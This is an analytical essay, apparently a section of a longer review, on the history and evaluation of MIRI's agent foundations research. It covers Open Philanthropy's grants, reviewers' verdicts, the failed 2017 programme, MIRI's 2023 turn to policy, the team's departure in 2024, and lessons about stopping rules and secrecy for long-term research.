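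In 2017, earlier than planned, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had refused in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

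After weighing its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, but had become more confident that there was a "nontrivial chance" of it being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance even if most of its advisers expect nothing to come of it. But the increase in funding does not measure a year's progress, because Dewey and Christiano had already reviewed logical induction in 2016. Since then, MIRI had written it up and another expert had praised it.

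One enthusiastic review is strong evidence if good reviews are as rare as MIRI predicted, but weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. If the research is poor and each reader still has a 5% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one of twelve likes it is about 46%. Open Philanthropy wanted reviewers with a rare combination of reputation and interest in safety, so it could not keep asking people until somebody said yes.

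The critic who had argued with Soares had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman asked him to pay the money to MIRI.

A review like the one in 2016 can establish whether specialists find mistakes in particular papers and think the results are new or difficult, but not whether a whole line of research is worthwhile. The sample was also small. Open Philanthropy left out a paper on how agents can learn about other agents as complex as themselves because it didn't fit the other criteria, although Soares had given it at least a 40% chance of a good verdict. Open Philanthropy also believed at the time that safety research is most effective when researchers work closely with the latest machine learning, so it was more likely to favour other approaches.

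### Few supporters among AI researchers

Dewey counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers supported it, even though he thought most philosophers had wrongly neglected MIRI's decision theory. He treated the two differently because at least a few philosophers had vouched for the decision theory, and he knew of no similar group for HRAD. The reviewer behind the 2017 grant is a partial exception, since praising logical induction does not amount to supporting all of HRAD.

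Dewey also doubted that MIRI's unusual style could explain the reviews. The reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised the HOL paper. He would have expected people put off by the style to be more dismissive and make more mistakes. He was only moderately confident of this for the outside reviewers, but more confident for the advisers, whom he knew much better.

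AI researchers have reasons to neglect this work that are unrelated to its quality. Soares deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit established fields, hoping that some deep problems were merely awkward for the usual methods. Academics might struggle to publish work on such questions. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers reluctant to associate with it. These reasons explain why most researchers never looked at HRAD, but they don't explain as well why people who read the papers carefully were still unimpressed.

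Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested he might understand the value of the work better. But people who like a subject are more likely to keep thinking about it, and four advisers are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

HRAD's lack of supporters among AI researchers is fairly good evidence that it does not fit machine learning, since they know machine learning systems well and would benefit from a theory that explained them. It is weaker evidence about whether HRAD is a sound theory of ideal agents, because few AI researchers have reason to study such agents.

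### Later verdicts

Christiano's view of MIRI was harsher by 2022, when he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He was replying to Yudkowsky, whose confidence that alignment was extremely difficult was based largely on his own experience of working on it. Christiano thought people had not worked on alignment enough to know how hard it was. For example, he did not consider MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable.

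His criticism of MIRI therefore leaves more hope that the problems MIRI worked on can be solved. If its researchers were poorly equipped, a better team might succeed. Christiano also noted that researchers in other fields often choose problems they think they can solve, whereas people work on alignment because it is important. This makes slow progress less surprising, but it is no reason to expect faster progress.

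Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky's predictions often concerned a later stage of AI development, which made his record impossible to assess. He argued that if the previous 20 years had given Yudkowsky good evidence for his intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who did not share them. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose.

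Christiano also doubted that early AI systems would cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, as FairBot does. He expected their code to be so messy that they would have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a continuing division in AI safety, with Christiano and most industry safety researchers on one side and most of MIRI and the agent foundations community on the other. People's verdicts on progress may therefore partly reflect what they already believed about alignment.

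In 2025, critics of Altair's essay complained more about the lack of any prediction that could turn out wrong than about easy proofs. The UK's AI Security Institute was more favourable, including agent foundations in its research agenda, but its interest is a better sign for theory connected to real systems than for the original programme.

### Measuring progress without applications

Critics of agent foundations have judged its technical quality, pace, relevance and ability to persuade outsiders. Even a single paper can rate well on one of these and poorly on another. The HOL paper was impressive as logic, but one adviser thought it had little relevance to safety.

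Persuasiveness is a poor measure of research with no expected near-term payoff. Most people take an interest in a theory when they can use it, so one that nobody can use for decades will have few admirers even if it is right. The opinions worth collecting are those of people who have studied the work closely and had no prior reason to like it.

Technical quality is a good standard for judging such research, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone applies it. Theorists can now use the proof assistant Lean to settle disputes like the one the reviewers had over the paper on delays. But a correct proof may answer a useless question, and difficulty is an even worse sign of value now that AI systems can produce difficult proofs.

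Pace is a fair measure of progress if theorists say in advance which questions they want to answer and what would count as an answer. Counting papers or comparing the output with a graduate student's is much less informative, since it mostly measures effort. Soares gave percentages for what reviewers would think of MIRI's papers. Similar forecasts about the research itself would have been more useful to a funder, along with a date by which a lack of results would change Soares's mind.

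Relevance matters most, and although nobody can observe it directly until someone applies the theory, people can check the assumptions it depends on much sooner. The advisers in 2016 thought the research was least likely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One of them wrote that *Inductive Coherence* might prove relevant if future AI looked radically different from the deep learning systems of the time. Halfway through that 20-year period, deep learning still produces the most capable systems, so there is already some evidence about relevance, most of it unfavourable.

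## What MIRI stopped doing, and what that shows

In December 2020 Soares wrote that a MIRI research project had "largely failed". He was describing a programme of mostly unpublished research, involving much more programming, that MIRI had started in 2017. People sometimes mistakenly quote this as an admission that agent foundations had failed. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2020) announced that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the 2017 programme. It also named two pieces of agent foundations research, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as the most interesting work it had made public that year.

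One reader took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that this work was continuing and that MIRI was scaling back only the newer research. The reader had been using "agent foundations" for any attempt to understand the basics of agency, which would include the 2017 programme.

| Period | MIRI's main focus | What happened to agent foundations |
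|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the alignment field outside MIRI get started | It was the main research programme |
| 2017–2020 | The 2017 programme | It continued alongside |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan | MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale and did not try to expand the agent foundations team |
| 2023 to June 2024 | Policy and communications | The team stayed while MIRI's leaders decided its future |
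| From July 2024 | Policy and communications | The team had left |

MIRI had changed direction several times before 2013. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people interested in catastrophic risks and better reasoning. Agent foundations was its main focus for only about four years.

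### The 2017 programme

MIRI's *2018 Update* is the fullest public account of the programme. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. The method works on a wide range of tasks but produces networks that nobody understands well. MIRI wanted a new basis for AI that was also widely applicable but easier to understand and align. It wasn't trying to compete on speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

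MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, including experiments on deeper alignment problems than any previously put into a computer environment. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language that treats programs as mathematical functions, and drew on type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions into kinds and rules out meaningless combinations. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a precursor to the work around 2015.

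Little else is public. MIRI had decided to keep its research private by default because it was afraid of speeding up AI, and Soares withheld the technical details.

The programme had the same purpose as agent foundations. Soares wrote that it tackled the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this either. MIRI could speed it up by hiring, because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI's yearly spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, though this paid for much besides the programme, including moving staff during the pandemic.

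In November 2018 Soares reported that nobody involved expected the research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to ways to address all the basic problems of alignment. A year later, MIRI described "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results, and a year after that its leaders gave up on the research.

Soares used "largely failed" to mean that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main work. He didn't know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out the research badly, the subject might be very hard, or the theory behind the programme might be flawed. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. But he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so they should drop a project that was moving too slowly and try something with a real chance of influencing the first advanced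 AI systems. Some staff tried to rescue the programme, others moved on to different experiments, and some left MIRI.

This failure is relevant to agent foundations. The same leaders had chosen both lines of research, for similar reasons, and the 2017 programme had more engineers and more contact with working software. If it failed because the theory was flawed, agent foundations may share the flaw. If it failed because MIRI managed it badly, the failure is much weaker evidence against agent foundations. Soares couldn't tell which was the cause, and outsiders have even less information.

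### Why MIRI put policy first

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan and explaining why it thought the world was in such danger. During 2023 it made policy and communications its priority. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained why in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. MIRI now hoped for an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to prepare the laws and technology they would need to stop that progress later.

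MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and as a result those staff thought it more plausible that developers could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their estimate of the probability of doom.

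Bourgon thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

The update also reports a poll from autumn 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers said how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a definition from Metaculus. The majority predicted less than ten years, and the median was 9. The mean was 14.6 because one researcher answered 52. The median falls in about 2032, the same year as the Metaculus estimate from July 2026, so these timelines were not unusually short.

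Nine years was also roughly the time since MIRI had published its first agenda. In that time, theorists had come close to solving one of the agenda's problems, logical uncertainty, and only in theory. Someone who expected the same pace to continue could reasonably doubt that they would finish the agenda in another nine years.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the same update. She agreed that MIRI could help with regulation in the short term, but she thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work on safety standards, with MIRI's agent foundations experience informing the theory. She also thought that influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus were more promising than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

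Thiergart was defending research in general, and favoured moving it towards questions whose answers would be useful sooner. This partly happened. Stewart (2024) reported in *April 2024 Newsletter* that Thiergart and Peter Barnett were starting a team to study the technical side of AI regulation, which they hoped to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year. MIRI was therefore recruiting researchers while it was deciding whether to keep its theorists.

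### The end of the agent foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue its work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they had become more pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it become a separate group that used MIRI's legal status but had its own restricted funding, but decided against both. The newsletter praised the team's "stellar work".

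Abram Demski, a member of the team, confirmed the news more bluntly in August. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024), he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had not yet secured funding, so he had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same work. He planned to work mainly on tiling agents, the problem of trusting a successor.

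MIRI does not seem to have needed the money, since at the end of the year it had enough in reserve for about two more years (MIRI, 2024).

In the comments on MIRI's June newsletter, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would not support research to be done during the pause. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, answered that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought the research was a net benefit and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment research in future.

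### Three readings of the retreat

MIRI's leaders might have scaled back this research because they thought the theory was wrong, thought it was progressing too slowly, or had found a better use for their effort. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The theory was wrong | The leaders identify a mistake, advise others to stop, and perhaps think better of rival approaches | They named no mistake in agent foundations, praised the team and remained pessimistic about rival approaches |
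| The theory was too slow | The leaders talk about time, withdraw as AI advances, and want the research to continue if there is more time | They cited time and rapid progress in AI, but chose not to keep the team in preparation for a pause |
| Another use of effort looked better | The retreat follows a new opportunity, and people and money move to it | MIRI turned to policy after the public proved receptive, and hired more communications staff |

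Little in the record suggests that MIRI found the theory to be wrong. The newsletter's praise is weak evidence against that idea, because organisations are usually polite about departing colleagues. Demski's account is better evidence. He says several people at MIRI encouraged him to continue his research, which would be odd if they had thought it was mistaken.

MIRI's leaders wrote in 2020 that losing hope in the 2017 programme had not made them more optimistic about the alternatives, and that whatever they did next probably wouldn't resemble what was popular elsewhere. Bourgon's 2024 update still described most of the field as either missing the central difficulties or assuming them away. Dewey may have been right to prefer training systems to reason as people do, but MIRI's retreat is not evidence that he was.

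The reason MIRI gave most directly for stopping was that the research was too slow, which fits the poll and the reaction to GPT-4. But slowness doesn't explain everything. If time had been the only problem, MIRI could have prepared cheaply for the pause it wanted by sponsoring a small team that raised its own money.

A footnote to the 2024 update helps explain this. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. On this view, giving today's theorists more time might not help much. But the reader who questioned MIRI's decision had already considered such a plan, and pointed out that smarter people would presumably want as much earlier research as possible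 to start from.

The timing fits the idea that MIRI had found something better to do. In 2017 it prioritized research that it could expand by hiring engineers, and in 2023 it prioritized policy after the public response surprised it. MIRI announced no failure in agent foundations before either change. The team's departure in 2024 is harder to explain this way, since MIRI had money and could have let the team raise more. Keeping the team may have mainly taken up the leaders' attention, but MIRI did not say so.

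Slow progress and a better alternative explain most of MIRI's record. In the expected-value formula, MIRI's leaders lowered their estimate of the chance of finishing in time and raised their estimate of the alternative's value, but they gave no new reason to doubt that a finished theory would apply. A funder who expects AGI in 2050 could therefore accept everything MIRI reported and still pay for the research.

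The retreat is limited evidence even about speed. It depended largely on the judgement of two people who were pessimistic about almost every technical approach, so their pessimism about agent foundations shouldn't change anyone's mind much. They had also lost hope in the particular research MIRI was funding. One outside observer agreed that this research probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but remained optimistic about other theoretical work, including natural abstractions.

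During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, an employee giving a personal opinion defended the original decision to do the research. The employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it led to essentially nothing. That push sounds like the 2017 programme, although the dates don't quite match.

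The employee was right to judge a bet by more than its result. A project with a 10% chance of success will fail nine times out of ten, and may still be worth trying. But checking whether it was a good bet requires knowing what odds people gave it beforehand. The employee thought MIRI's percentages for its projects had been fairly accurate, but gave no figures.

### Lessons for long bets

MIRI warned donors in 2017 that with experiments, "most things tried don't work". It didn't say what result or date would make it stop. In 2018 Soares wrote that many of his colleagues had an idea of which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he didn't list them. To MIRI's credit, it did stop after about four years and admitted the failure publicly. But it based the decision on how much hope two people had left, which nobody else could check.

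MIRI did make some forecasts about agent foundations. In March 2017 it predicted its progress that year in several areas, on a scale where 1 meant "limited", 3 meant "modest" and 5 meant "sizable". In its review of the year, MIRI gave its progress in decision theory a 3, as predicted, and it gave the same mark to each of the two previous years. These forecasts were better than none, but MIRI was marking its own work, and almost any year's research could be described as modest progress. A forecast that named a particular theorem would have been a much stricter test.

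Better stopping rules could also help people find out why a project failed. Suppose a team divides a problem into ten steps and has nine years to finish. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to separate the causes that Soares could not:

- If the team completes only one step in three years, the other nine would take 27 more years at that pace, and only six are left. The project is too slow, even if the theory is right.
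- If the team proves that a necessary step is impossible, the theory is wrong, and it should stop however much time remains.
- If another team starts from the same notes and moves much faster, the original team was probably doing the work badly.

Research rarely divides into equal steps, and a breakthrough may make the last nine steps easier than the first. A team could allow for this by having outsiders review the project when it misses a target, instead of stopping it automatically.

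Secrecy makes such a review much harder. Outsiders can't judge whether the 2017 programme failed because of its theory or its management, and anyone with a similar idea may repeat the same mistakes. Agent foundations has the same problem, because MIRI kept most of its other research private too and warned in 2020 that the public part was unrepresentative. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled across a solution to the original tiling agents problem. He said the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he wasn't spending much time on papers.

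Secrecy can also harm the research itself. Demski came away from MIRI somewhat burned out by the secrecy. He wrote that there had always been an idea that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. He thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. An insider who had opposed MIRI's direction in 2017 later doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public work, but admitted that disillusionment might have affected this judgement.

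MIRI's fear of speeding up AI is a serious reason not to publish everything. But MIRI can still show its work to reviewers in confidence, as it had already done when it showed logical induction to Dewey and Christiano. A funder could ask for a similar review of a private programme every year or two and publish only the reviewers' general conclusions.

The agent foundations team was also vulnerable because it depended on one organisation and on two sponsors within it. When those sponsors lost hope, the team lost both its salaries and its institutional home at once. Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the process that led to the decision, and afterwards on applications for grants and jobs. A programme meant to last for decades shouldn't have to stop whenever one funder changes its mind.

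Someone outside the team had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision but never published it. After talking to the researchers, this person decided the team would be better off in its own organisation, which could raise money and choose its research without persuading leaders who expected little from that research. By June 2024 the person had spent several weeks trying to arrange this. The team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. Setting one up would have been easier years earlier, while the team still had salaries and enthusiastic sponsors.

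Infra-Bayesianism depended less on MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported in its mid-year update that this research was continuing, with recent contributions from participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. ALTER was also separating the research more fully from its other work, and was excited about a new source of British government funding for mathematical AI research.

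The 2017 programme seems to have left less for others to continue than the agent foundations researchers did, who had published definitions, theorems and open problems that anyone could use without asking MIRI. The programme's details were private, and some of its staff went into quite different work. Kmett, a Haskell programmer and former MIRI researcher, became head of software at Groq, which makes chips that speed up AI. He wrote that he wanted to make such hardware more useful for the kinds of computation that people can reason about. His is one case, and there is no public list of where everyone went.
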